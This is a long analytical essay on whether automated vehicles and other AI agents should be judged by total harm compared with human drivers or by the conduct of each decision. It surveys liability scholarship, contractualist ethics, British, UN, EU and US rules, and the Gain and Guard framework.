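In *The Reasonable Computer*, Ryan Abbott (2018), a professor of law and medicine, uses total harm to decide which legal rule should apply. He explains that the victim of a human driver usually has to prove carelessness, whereas the supplier of a computer that causes the same injury is probably strictly liable. This makes automation more expensive even when it would prevent injuries. Abbott would let suppliers avoid strict liability if they can show that their computer is safer than a reasonable person.

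A supplier that passed would still have to pay for an individual accident if a court found the computer's act negligent by the standard it would apply to a person. So under Abbott's rule, a robotaxi company with an excellent record could qualify for the milder form of liability and still lose a case over a pedestrian its car had dragged. Of the writers who favour automation on grounds of total harm, Abbott comes closest to combining the two tests.

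Abbott's more radical proposal is to judge human defendants by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than humans and practical to use instead. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo claims that an attentive human would have hit the girl at more than twice the speed its car did. That driver might not be liable at all under today's law, but under Abbott's rule could have to pay for the extra harm done at the higher speed. People could still drive, but as computers improved, drivers would become liable for almost any injury they caused.

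The law already holds clumsy people to a standard that some of them cannot meet, so there is precedent for this, harsh as it sounds. The bigger difficulty is that a computer can be safer on average and still make worse decisions than a careful human in some situations. A human driver who passed a stopped school bus could point out that Waymo's cars had done the same. To prevent that defence, a court would have to imagine a computer without such faults, and would need some idea of careful driving to know which faults to remove.

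Abbott's confidence in automation also rests partly on a federal figure that 94% of crashes involve human error. Pankey (2023) notes that critics consider claims based on this figure misleading. Even if the figure is right, computers would not prevent 94% of crashes, because they make errors too and cannot avoid every crash caused by other people's mistakes.

Abbott extends the argument to medicine, where he thinks a computer need only be better than doctors to improve safety. In 2019 law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and computer scientist Joelle Pineau concluded that if diagnostic programs became better than doctors, existing malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use the programs. Courts have reasoned this way before, as when they held tug owners liable for not carrying radios.

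They warn that doctors would then stop exercising their own judgement. A doctor who wrongly overruled the program would be hard to defend in court, so it would be safer to agree with it every time. Over the years, new programs would be trained increasingly on diagnoses made by older ones, and fewer doctors would be able to spot a mistake. A rule meant to improve care could end up making it worse. The three scholars therefore recommend changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

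A comparison of totals can hide this problem because it is usually between the agent and a human working alone. Suppose doctors miss 10 cancers in every 100, a program misses 5, and a doctor who thinks independently and also consults the program misses 2. The program does better than doctors alone, but a hospital whose doctors always defer to it would miss 5 cancers instead of 2. A regulator that wants the lowest total has to compare every practical arrangement, including those where people and agents check each other.

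### Permitting a technology and answering a victim

When an official decides whether to license a driving agent, nobody yet knows who will be hurt under either choice. If the agent would injure 25 people and human drivers would injure 100, refusing the licence means accepting 75 more injuries. That is a strong reason to grant it, if the figures are sound and there is no better option, such as a short delay to fix a known fault.

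The same figures are much less useful for answering someone the agent has already injured. In the example based on Wagner's argument, 15 of the 25 victims would have been unharmed if a human had been driving. The computer spared 90 other people, but that doesn't help the 15. The company's best answer is that everyone, including these 15, faced a lower risk before the accidents, much as the Ethics Commission said of vaccination. The company cannot honestly give that answer to road workers or anyone else whose risk went up.

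Even where everyone's risk did fall, that justifies running the service but not each of its errors. The pedestrian whom the Cruise robotaxi dragged does not have to argue that a human should have been driving. She can compare what happened with what would have happened if the same robotaxi had stayed where it was after the impact. The fleet would have prevented the same injuries elsewhere in either case, so they do not affect the comparison.

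A government could permit an agent based on its total harm and still compensate the people it injures. Abbott cites research suggesting that the American vaccine injury fund protected companies from liability and so encouraged them to develop vaccines. A similar fund for robotaxis could pay a victim's medical bills without a trial, but the payment would not settle whether the car should have moved.

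## Why judge an agent decision by decision?

In court, a good record does not excuse a careless act, although it may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They think the same rule should apply to a company whose cars halve road deaths, unless a legislature deliberately exempts it.

The comparison works best when the company could have avoided the error and kept the benefit. A person who saves lives can keep saving them without killing anyone, and a car can have a low crash rate without running red lights. Some injuries, such as those caused by sensitive braking, are harder to separate from the benefit, but a careful driver might defend that setting and could not defend running a red light.

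### The reasonable driver rule

Koopman and Widen imagine a car whose manufacturer has told the owner to take a nap. While the owner sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the owner. It is not yet clear under American law who is responsible for such a death. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category, the "computer driver", so that a victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer.

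The computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. It would breach that duty if it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse would normally count as a breach, as it does for people. If the computer drove as well as an attentive, unimpaired human, the manufacturer would not be liable under the rule, even if a computer that reacted faster could have avoided the crash.

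Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the manufacturer pays because it is the one that can make the software safer. The manufacturer keeps the defences a human driver would have. Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a speeding motorist, whose injuries cost $1 million, and the jury puts 30% of the blame on the motorist. Under pure comparative fault, the manufacturer pays $700,000. If the motorist were 60% to blame, the manufacturer would pay $400,000 under that system, but nothing in a state that rejects claims from people at least half at fault. Where contributory negligence still applies, any fault by the motorist defeats the claim.

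The rule gets more complicated when a person and a computer share the driving. A manufacturer could blame the person for failing to rescue the car at the last second, making them a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* therefore divides driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets out who is responsible in each. The car has to monitor whether the person is paying attention, and the person has to step in when they could reasonably be expected to know they should. Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, drafted for legislatures to adopt, adds a takeover period in which a court could not hold the person contributorily negligent.

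Not everyone thinks the law needs a computer driver. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* is optimistic that product liability, the law on defective goods, can adapt to these cars as it has to earlier technologies. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability, but only as a last resort. To win a product liability case, a victim may need experts to find the fault in millions of lines of software and show that a better design was possible, whereas video alone may be enough to win a negligence case against a car for running a red light. Since most crashes are ordinary, that seems a good reason to offer both routes.

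A more serious objection is that the rule could deter a safer technology, because courts would not credit the manufacturer with the injuries its software prevented. Still, the rule is milder than the liability Marchant and Bazzi feared, since a lawyer could not win by arguing that the machine should have outperformed a careful human.

How much the rule deters depends on the cost per mile. If Waymo were negligent in every one of its roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and paid $50,000 each time, it would pay 3.5 cents a mile, very little compared with a taxi fare. But a single award of $100 million, spread over every driverless mile Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026, would add 37 cents a mile. A few very large verdicts are therefore a bigger threat to the technology than the standard of care, and a legislature could limit awards without changing that standard.

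The rule can also be too lenient. It applies only after somebody has suffered a loss, so it imposes no liability when a car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction. A company can also avoid blame without being safe. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers rear-end twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, with the other driver always at fault, and would count all of those crashes against the fleet. They still consider a positive risk balance necessary, but not sufficient.

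### When the total falls but somebody's risk rises

Risk transfer is a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk to some identifiable group. The earlier example, a technology that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, comes from Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021). In another example, from Koopman and Widen, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus.

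Koopman and Widen worry about children, road workers, cyclists, disabled people, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. They also count the transfer of risk over time. A company that launches cars before they are safe, to learn from the cars' mistakes, puts current road users at risk to benefit future ones.

Ordinary buses already divide risk unevenly, but whether a vehicle transfers risk to people outside it can depend on how the analyst measures exposure. In Goodall's American figures, a bus passenger is about 95% less likely to die per mile than someone in a car, but a bus kills about twice as many people outside it per mile as a car does. Per hour, a bus kills about 15% fewer outsiders than a car because buses are slower, and a full bus also replaces many cars.

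Supporters of an aggregate target can address risk transfer by adding subgroup floors, which require the agent to be no worse than the reference human for any listed group or type of situation. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm. The imagined school-bus and pedestrian cases would both fail such a test, and nobody would have to review individual decisions.

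Floors are much harder to enforce with real data. If a group suffers 1% of road deaths, human drivers kill one of its members about every 7.4 billion miles. An agent would need to drive some 22 billion miles without such a death to show that it was no worse. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 20 groups and fails any agent that looks worse than human drivers for at least one of them at the usual 5% significance level. If the checks are independent, an agent exactly as safe as humans for all 20 groups has a 64% chance of failing by bad luck. The list may also omit a group that nobody thinks of until after the cars have hit some of its members.

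Even with perfect data, floors would not deal with every objection. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians, 20 of them by failing to stop at signs, and the self-driving cars kill 10. The self-driving cars kill fewer pedestrians both in total and at stop signs, so they pass a floor for each. But all ten victims would have lived if the car had stopped as the law requires. They can object to how the car drove even though they can't object that somebody else gained at their expense.

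A conduct standard doesn't guarantee a fair distribution of risk. Careful drivers vary in how much room they leave, so a car could always give lorries the widest gap a careful driver would leave and cyclists the narrowest without breaching the standard. Over millions of journeys, this could put cyclists in more danger. Risk transfer is therefore mainly an argument for subgroup floors. Reviewing conduct helps when there is too little data to enforce a floor, because a regulator can check how a car behaves in work zones long before it has driven 22 billion miles.

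### What does each person have a right to object to?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up harms to different people at all. T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known theory of this kind, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suikkanen summarises it in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* as the view that right actions are those that people can justify to others on grounds the others could not reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped in a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks, but freeing him would interrupt the broadcast. No viewer's objection to the interruption is as strong as his objection to being left there, so the station should free him, however many millions are watching.

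Road safety makes this harder, because when a government licenses robotaxis, nobody knows who will be hurt. Contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or what actually happens to them (the ex post view). Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, and robotaxis would kill 50.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis, with the risk spread evenly | Robotaxis, with every death among 10,000 schoolchildren |
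|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly risk to each of these children | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Yearly risk to each other resident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | None |

On the ex ante view, if the risk is spread evenly, nobody can object to the robotaxis on grounds of safety, because each person's risk has halved. Here contractualists reach the same verdict as someone who compares totals, without adding up harms across people. If all the deaths fall on the schoolchildren, the total is the same, but each child's risk is fifty times higher than it was with human drivers. Their objection is much stronger than anyone else's objection to keeping human drivers, so contractualists who hold this view would reject the robotaxis. The ex ante view can therefore support an aggregate target, as long as the total isn't reduced by putting particular people at greater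 risk.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view with a choice between two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a limp. The second leaves 999 in every 1,000 completely healthy, but the other one dies. If nobody can tell which children will die, Frick would choose the second vaccine, because it gives each child the better prospect. If the doctors know which 1,000 children will die, those children have a decisive objection to it.

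On the ex post view, the second vaccine is hard to justify in either case, since some children will die and their objection is stronger than that of a child with a limp. The same reasoning would rule out a lot of ordinary driving, because no one's convenience matters as much as another person's life. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) describes the resulting dilemma. Most public policy is difficult to justify if actual outcomes count, but if only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the ex ante view. Scanlon's remarks on risk are closer to a conduct standard. He thought a ban on all risky behaviour would restrict everyone too much, so people can demand only reasonable precautions of each other.

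On the ex ante view, the verdict in the vaccine case depends on whether the doctors know which children will die, even though 1,000 die either way. Suikkanen objects that this kind of information should not matter morally. If it did, a robotaxi company that never investigated whom its cars endangered might seem to face fewer objections than one that did. Suikkanen would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

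Critics also say the ex ante view could permit terrible policies. A lottery that selected a few people for fatal medical experiments might lower everyone's risk of dying, but no doctor could justify seizing the person selected. Frick answers that people who carry out a policy must be able to justify each stage when they reach it. Once a pedestrian is under a robotaxi, the risk is no longer spread across a city, and the car's next move has to be justifiable to her. This requirement is very close to a conduct standard, at least when the agent can tell who is in danger.

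Compensation is another difficulty for the ex ante view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the pedestrian had good reason to accept the risk beforehand, it is hard to say on this view why she would have a claim to compensation afterwards, though most people would probably think she has one.

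### Checking conduct before the miles exist

Engineers can find out whether a car stops for a school bus without driving it 222 million miles. They can park a bus on a closed track, extend its stop arm and send the car towards it fifty times. A conduct test like this is much better at finding a bad agent than at proving that an agent is good. Driving past the bus once is enough to show a fault, but if the car stops all fifty times, its failure rate could still be about 6%, and the track may lack the glare and traffic of a real street.

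A good crash record also does little to predict what a fleet will do when many cars have problems at the same time. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a faulty update, a power cut and an overloaded phone network. Engineers can at least simulate a power cut and see whether the cars behave sensibly.

### What the public expects

The British government has asked members of the public what they understand by a "careful and competent" driver, the phrase in its law on automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. The organisers showed participants casualty figures, let them question an expert and gave them driving scenarios to sort.

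People described good driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space, staying calm and adjusting their speed to the conditions. They did not naturally describe it in terms of casualty figures, and few knew how often people crash. They felt that arriving without incident was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. The researchers recommend that the government specify how automated vehicles should behave and treat safer roads as the result of that behaviour rather than evidence of it.

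Participants still wanted statistics. In a survey after the workshops, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world data on crashes and injuries, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The share who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that some of this increase may be due to a graph that placed such drivers well above average. The participants were also not a representative sample of the country.

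In surveys that measure acceptable risk numerically, people want machines to be much safer than human drivers. Goodall reviews one by Peng Liu and colleagues of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half of them would accept 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated ones, about a seventh as many. Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate automated cars that were 75–80% safer than human drivers and would broadly accept ones that were about 99% safer. Goodall warns that the survey quoted crash rates about a quarter as high as American ones, which may have influenced the answers.

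In another survey that Goodall reviews, Michael Nees asked 504 people online to compare automated cars with drivers ranked by safety. Most wanted a car as safe as the top 5% of drivers. But 81% also thought they were safer than the median driver, though at most half of drivers can be. Goodall adds that many people never crash, so a car might have to avoid all crashes to rank with the safest drivers.

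These demands go well beyond careful human driving. Goodall used recordings of more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles to estimate how often careful people crash. The drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious for about 18.7% of their driving, but only 12.3% of their crashes happened then, so the average crash rate was about 1.5 times the careful rate. Most of the difference comes from paying attention. The recordings include minor scrapes, and alcohol is a bigger factor in fatal crashes, so the gap between average and careful drivers is probably wider for deaths.

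Being unhappy with human drivers does not seem to make people much keener on automated ones. Rafe and Das analysed a nationally representative American survey by the Pew Research Center in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). People who worried more about dangerous driving in their area were slightly more inclined to think AI would drive better than humans. But they were also warier of AI in general, which made them less inclined to think so, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

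People who ask for a car that is 80% or 99% safer are asking for a stricter aggregate target, so their answers don't show how they would judge single decisions. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will nevertheless judge robotaxis crash by crash, with news readers asking whether they would have avoided each crash themselves. He acknowledges that hindsight and overconfidence will affect their answers. He may well be right about how people will react, but readers' overconfidence in their own driving is a poor reason to declare a car unsafe.

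The British participants gave a better reason when they said that good drivers are predictable. People step onto a crossing because they expect drivers to stop. If a car rarely crashes but occasionally does something no human driver would do, the people around it cannot easily protect themselves. Everyone who uses the road therefore has a reason to want a conduct standard, whatever they think of their own driving.

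Koopman also imagines robotaxis that cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but the 40 deaths are all so horrific that they would look like deliberate killings if a human had been driving. He doubts that the public would forgive the companies, though he grants that the benefit might be large enough to make the deaths acceptable. Public anger could lead to a ban but would not justify one, because another 39,960 people would die each year if people went back to driving themselves. People would still be right to insist that the companies find out why their cars killed those 40 people and fix the fault.

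## How do driving laws and standards combine the two?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes a version of each test. Its section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The secretary must frame them with the aim that the vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would be without the vehicles.

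The aim of safer roads is a target for total harm across the country, so it depends on both how far the vehicles drive and how often they crash per mile. The comparison with careful and competent drivers could refer to total harm or to conduct, and the government has since based it mainly on conduct. The Act allows some infractions, since a vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but it doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

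### The Law Commissions' three options

The wording followed a long argument about how safe is safe enough. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public to choose between three standards and reported the results in January 2022.

| Standard | Support among 89 responses |
|---|---|
| A: As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
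| B: As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 |
| C: Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 |
| A modified version or something else | 38 |

Option C is the industry's positive risk balance. The few supporters of Option B thought it would be easier to measure than careful driving. Many of the other suggestions differed in what they would measure. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road. Cycling UK wanted a conduct standard, under which automated vehicles would never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test.

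Nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of the vehicles would justify more road injuries, so the Law Commissions treated a positive risk balance as the minimum. They let ministers decide whether to set a higher standard, because they saw how much risk the public should accept as a political question. But they insisted that the standard be measurable and include a comparison with the harm caused by British drivers.

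The commissioners knew that regulators could hardly measure overall safety before launch, so they wanted the standard mainly for use afterwards. If an automated vehicle killed someone, the regulator could either show that the vehicles were still safer overall or take action against them.

They also saw why a low standard might not satisfy people. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. Under a lenient target for total harm, a fleet could occasionally have the kind of collision that a drunk driver causes, and the regulator would have to accept it as part of the total.

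They proposed giving the regulator different powers for different findings. It could fine a company for breaking a road rule, or order improvements after an incident, even if the fleet's total harm was acceptable. It should not withdraw authorisation for incidents within the accepted total, unless they seemed likely to recur often enough to push the fleet over that total.

### Why the British draft has no numerical target

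The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) proposed ten principles. It set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Officials argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that exceeding the international rules would delay the vehicles and their benefits.

Eight of the ten principles describe how a vehicle should drive. It should:

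- obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
- stay under control
- anticipate hazards
- adapt to the road and weather
- behave predictably
- interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones
- respond safely to the emergency services
- drive itself only within the limits of its design

Under Principle 6, which is about outcomes, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than a subgroup floor because it seems to allow a proportionate increase. Elsewhere in the paper, officials say that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule out even a proportionate increase.

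Principle 10 requires designers to account for where the vehicle will operate. If a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, the human data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics don't separate those drivers from the rest, so the company would have to estimate their crash rate.

The department had considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. It gave four main reasons for leaving one out:

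1. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
2. It is hard to choose a benchmark, because risk varies by type of road and a target set too high could keep useful vehicles off the road.
3. Police records miss some collisions, and problems with data collection make some local figures unreliable.
4. Collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

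The shortage of data is a serious problem when comparing death rates. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a British accident-prevention charity's response to an earlier consultation, cites 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023. People drive roughly 330 billion miles a year there, so there is about one death per 200 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 610 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. It would take 200 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, about 60 years to cover that distance.

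Injuries are much more common. Police recorded 132,977 casualties in 2023, or about one per 2.5 million miles. About five years of data from the same 200 cars could show that their casualty rate was half that, if each casualty were independent and the police figures were complete. That is too late for the first authorisation but soon enough for a review of an established fleet.

The Act already requires such a review. Each year the transport secretary must report on how well the vehicles perform, including whether they are meeting the Act's two aims. Judging whether roads are safer "than they would otherwise be" seems to require a number for comparison, and a minister who publishes that number only after seeing the results could choose a flattering one. The department's reasons therefore support doing without a numerical target when authorising vehicles, but not when monitoring them.

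### Do careful vehicles add up to safer roads?

The Department for Transport expects that holding each vehicle to the standard of careful and competent drivers will also make roads safer overall. Officials argue that if each vehicle meets that standard, the vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers.

A vehicle that passes every test of its behaviour will probably also meet the standard for total harm, but this isn't guaranteed. An agent that does no more harm than humans in every type of case cannot do more harm in total, but examiners will be checking behaviour, not harm. A vehicle could pass every test by leaving the smallest gaps that a careful driver could justify, and over millions of miles it might injure more people than careful drivers do. It might also have a fault in a situation that nobody tested.

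The difference in safety between careful and average drivers leaves some room for such problems. In Goodall's American data, average drivers crash about 1.5 times as often as careful ones. If average drivers had 150 crashes over some distance, vehicles as safe as careful drivers would have 100, a third fewer.

Extra driving could cancel out that margin. Suppose robotaxis drive one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, much as Waymo's do in California, and their passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. The robotaxis cover twice the distance, so they have 200 crashes where the passengers would have had 150. The roads become more dangerous even though each robotaxi drives as carefully as the standard requires. The result would be worse if the passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

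Waymo's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes would easily outweigh a doubling of miles driven. But the draft doesn't require a reduction nearly that large, and testing a single vehicle can't show how much people will use it, so the government would have to check total harm separately.

### What people said about the draft

Industry groups supported the choice of behaviours over numbers. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade body techUK, supports the careful and competent standard as demanding and consistent with the international rules. It also asks for more guidance and for officials to judge "classes of behaviour proportionately and in context". *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the industry association ITS UK, calls the draft a strong and sensible foundation.

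Stewarts, a British law firm, wanted stronger protection for vulnerable people. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain that the firm objected to the phrase "be considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others because it sounded weaker than careful and competent driving. The firm also wanted vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk instead of merely seeking to minimise it.

In 2025, before the draft appeared, RoSPA argued that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because computers never get tired and can sense more than people. It also warned that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, and wanted regulators to track near misses and traffic offences as well as injuries.

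The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and there is no final statement yet. The department has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set a target of having the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027.

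### Rules elsewhere

Other governments and companies mix the tests in different ways.

| Scheme | What the vehicle must show | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act and draft principles | Careful and competent behaviour; safer roads overall | Behaviour at authorisation, both aims in a yearly review | The transport secretary |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | Type approval, followed by monitoring | National approval authorities |
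| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven vehicle | Type approval | National approval authorities |
| Planned American standards | A pass in set tests of behaviour | Before sale, with recalls for later faults | The manufacturer certifies and NHTSA enforces |
| Waymo's release criteria | Good collision avoidance, a low predicted crash rate and compliance with traffic rules | Before each software release | Waymo |

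The newest rules are the UN's, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Reports disagree on when they take effect. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, says in about a month. But The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the UN working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027. The British government also expected early 2027.

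A manufacturer will have to present evidence from simulation, track tests and public roads, and let auditors examine how it manages safety. Its cars must record safety data, and it must keep reporting on their performance after launch. The draft text that the British government quotes requires these cars to be at least as safe as if a competent and careful person were driving. Like the British Act, it doesn't specify whether to compare total harm or individual decisions, so each approval authority will have some discretion.

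That discretion matters because countries will rely on each other's approvals. The Korea Herald reports that under one of the two agreements, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China voted for identical rules under the other agreement, which doesn't provide for this. In Britain, a car with UN approval would still need the transport secretary's authorisation before it could legally drive itself.

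EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, is closer to an aggregate target. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. They point out that the regulation never defines risk itself, so manufacturers must infer its meaning from context.

As a guide, a footnote in the regulation suggests that a manufacturer could aim for no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour. The figure doesn't match the definition exactly, because it comes from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars, which cover careless drivers as well as careful ones. Proving that a vehicle meets it would also be hard. A company would need 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 cars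 about four years at 20 hours a day. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new model would therefore have to rely mainly on predictions, and the regulation allows it to use other measures.

The American plan is almost entirely about conduct. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (3 September 2026), the US Department of Transportation promised the country's first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency". NHTSA intends to ask for comments, identify the behaviours an automated vehicle needs and write tests for them. Stillman reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

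NHTSA wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. That is practical for a stopped school bus, because the right action is clear and engineers can set up the test on a track. Certainty is harder to achieve for a street full of parents and children at drop-off time, where careful drivers might choose different speeds. A manufacturer could also tune its software to the published tests. NHTSA will continue to handle individual incidents through recalls and enforcement, so it can still act on faults the tests miss. But nothing in the plan so far requires a fleet to cause less harm than human drivers.

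Waymo's published criteria for releasing software draw on both tests. Engineers compare the software with the company's model of an attentive driver in simulated emergencies, predict how often it will crash, and check how well it follows traffic rules. Waymo makes the release decision itself, so the company chooses how strict the criteria are. The August 2025 release presumably met them, but it led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

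### The Gain and Guard rule

Families for Safe Streets, the crash victims' group, calls its stricter combination Gain and Guard. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, describes it in the Streetsblog USA article *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. "Gain" requires a system to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across all its operational design domains. "Guard" requires it to be at least as safe as human drivers in each domain.

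A hypothetical system can pass the first part and fail the second. The table compares its injury crashes in three domains with those of human drivers over the same miles.

| Domain | Miles | Human drivers | Automated system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 60 million | 60 | 3 | 20 times safer |
| City streets in dry weather | 45 million | 135 | 9 | 15 times safer |
| City streets in heavy rain | 1 million | 5 | 8 | 60% more dangerous |
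| **All domains** | **106 million** | **200** | **20** | **10 times safer** |

With 20 crashes instead of 200, the system just meets the Gain requirement. It fails Guard because it has eight crashes in heavy rain, where human drivers would have five. If the regulator had looked only at the average, nobody would have had to fix the system's performance in heavy rain.

The failure would be hard to confirm from real crash records. A system exactly as safe as humans in heavy rain would have eight or more crashes about 13% of the time. If the company had to prove that its system was no worse than humans, it could have at most one crash in those million miles. A system twice as safe as humans would fail that test about 71% of the time. Dividing the domains more finely, by district or time of day, would make both problems worse.

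Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework, recognises this weakness. The newsletter recommends that states agree in advance on a shared list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each. It also recommends judging each domain by more common events, including minor crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations that hurt nobody. Counting violations would add the conduct standard to the Guard rule.

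Families for Safe Streets wants regulators to act on violations even if nobody gets hurt. Under its framework, persistent offences such as passing stopped school buses or blocking crosswalks would lead first to a review, then to suspension and finally to a loss of permission to operate. The group also wants companies to show that their systems detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

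The full tenfold requirement would apply only before large-scale commercial use. Smaller, supervised services could run earlier, at suggested thresholds of two and four times safer. This partly answers RAND's argument that waiting for very safe cars leads to more deaths, although a limited service saves fewer lives than a large one. Changing Lanes also argues that the requirement is realistic because Waymo has already met it, but Waymo claims a tenfold improvement only for serious injuries. Waymo's figure for all injury crashes would meet the fourfold threshold but not the tenfold one.

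### Ways of combining the tests

In late 2025, Waymo's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers, according to the company's figures, but kept driving past stopped school buses. A regulator could combine the tests of total harm and individual decisions in at least three ways, with different results for a fleet like that.

**Applying both tests at once** requires a fleet to cause less total harm than human drivers and also to keep its breaches of conduct standards below a set rate. Waymo's strong crash record would not have made up for its cars' breaches around school buses, so the company would have had to fix the fault or keep its cars away from the buses. This approach gives the public the most protection, but a regulator that sets the permitted rate too low could ban a service for a fault that rarely hurts anyone, even if the service prevents many injuries.

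**The law could license cars by their total harm and judge accidents by what each car did.** The Law Commissions' scheme comes close to this. Under it, Waymo would have kept its licence because of its overall record, but paid a penalty for each bus it passed. If one of its cars had hit a child, a court would have judged what that car did, whatever the fleet's record. The British draft largely reverses the order, testing conduct before launch and checking total harm afterwards. An examiner might then catch dangerous behaviour before anybody gets hurt, but Waymo's fault came from a software update, so the examiner would have had to retest the cars after the update.

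One way to combine the two is **an average with floors**, which requires the fleet to beat human drivers overall and be no worse than them in any listed situation or for any listed group. Around school buses, the result would have depended on whether the floor counted injuries or violations. Waymo had recorded no collisions there, so it would have passed a floor for injuries if the regulator accepted such a short record. Applying a floor for violations would have required knowing how often human drivers in Austin pass a stopped school bus when they meet one, and nobody had that figure.

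## How are AI agents outside driving judged today?

People who test AI agents outside driving mostly judge single decisions and report a breach rate. They rarely count actual harm or test humans in the same job.

### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI make the models behind many agents, and both publish rules for how those models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to consider what a conscientious, capable and ethical professional would do in its place. The examples of good conduct include working carefully when nobody will check, admitting mistakes and doing only what the people in charge have authorised. This standard is more demanding than the usual legal one because it describes an exemplary professional rather than a competent one.

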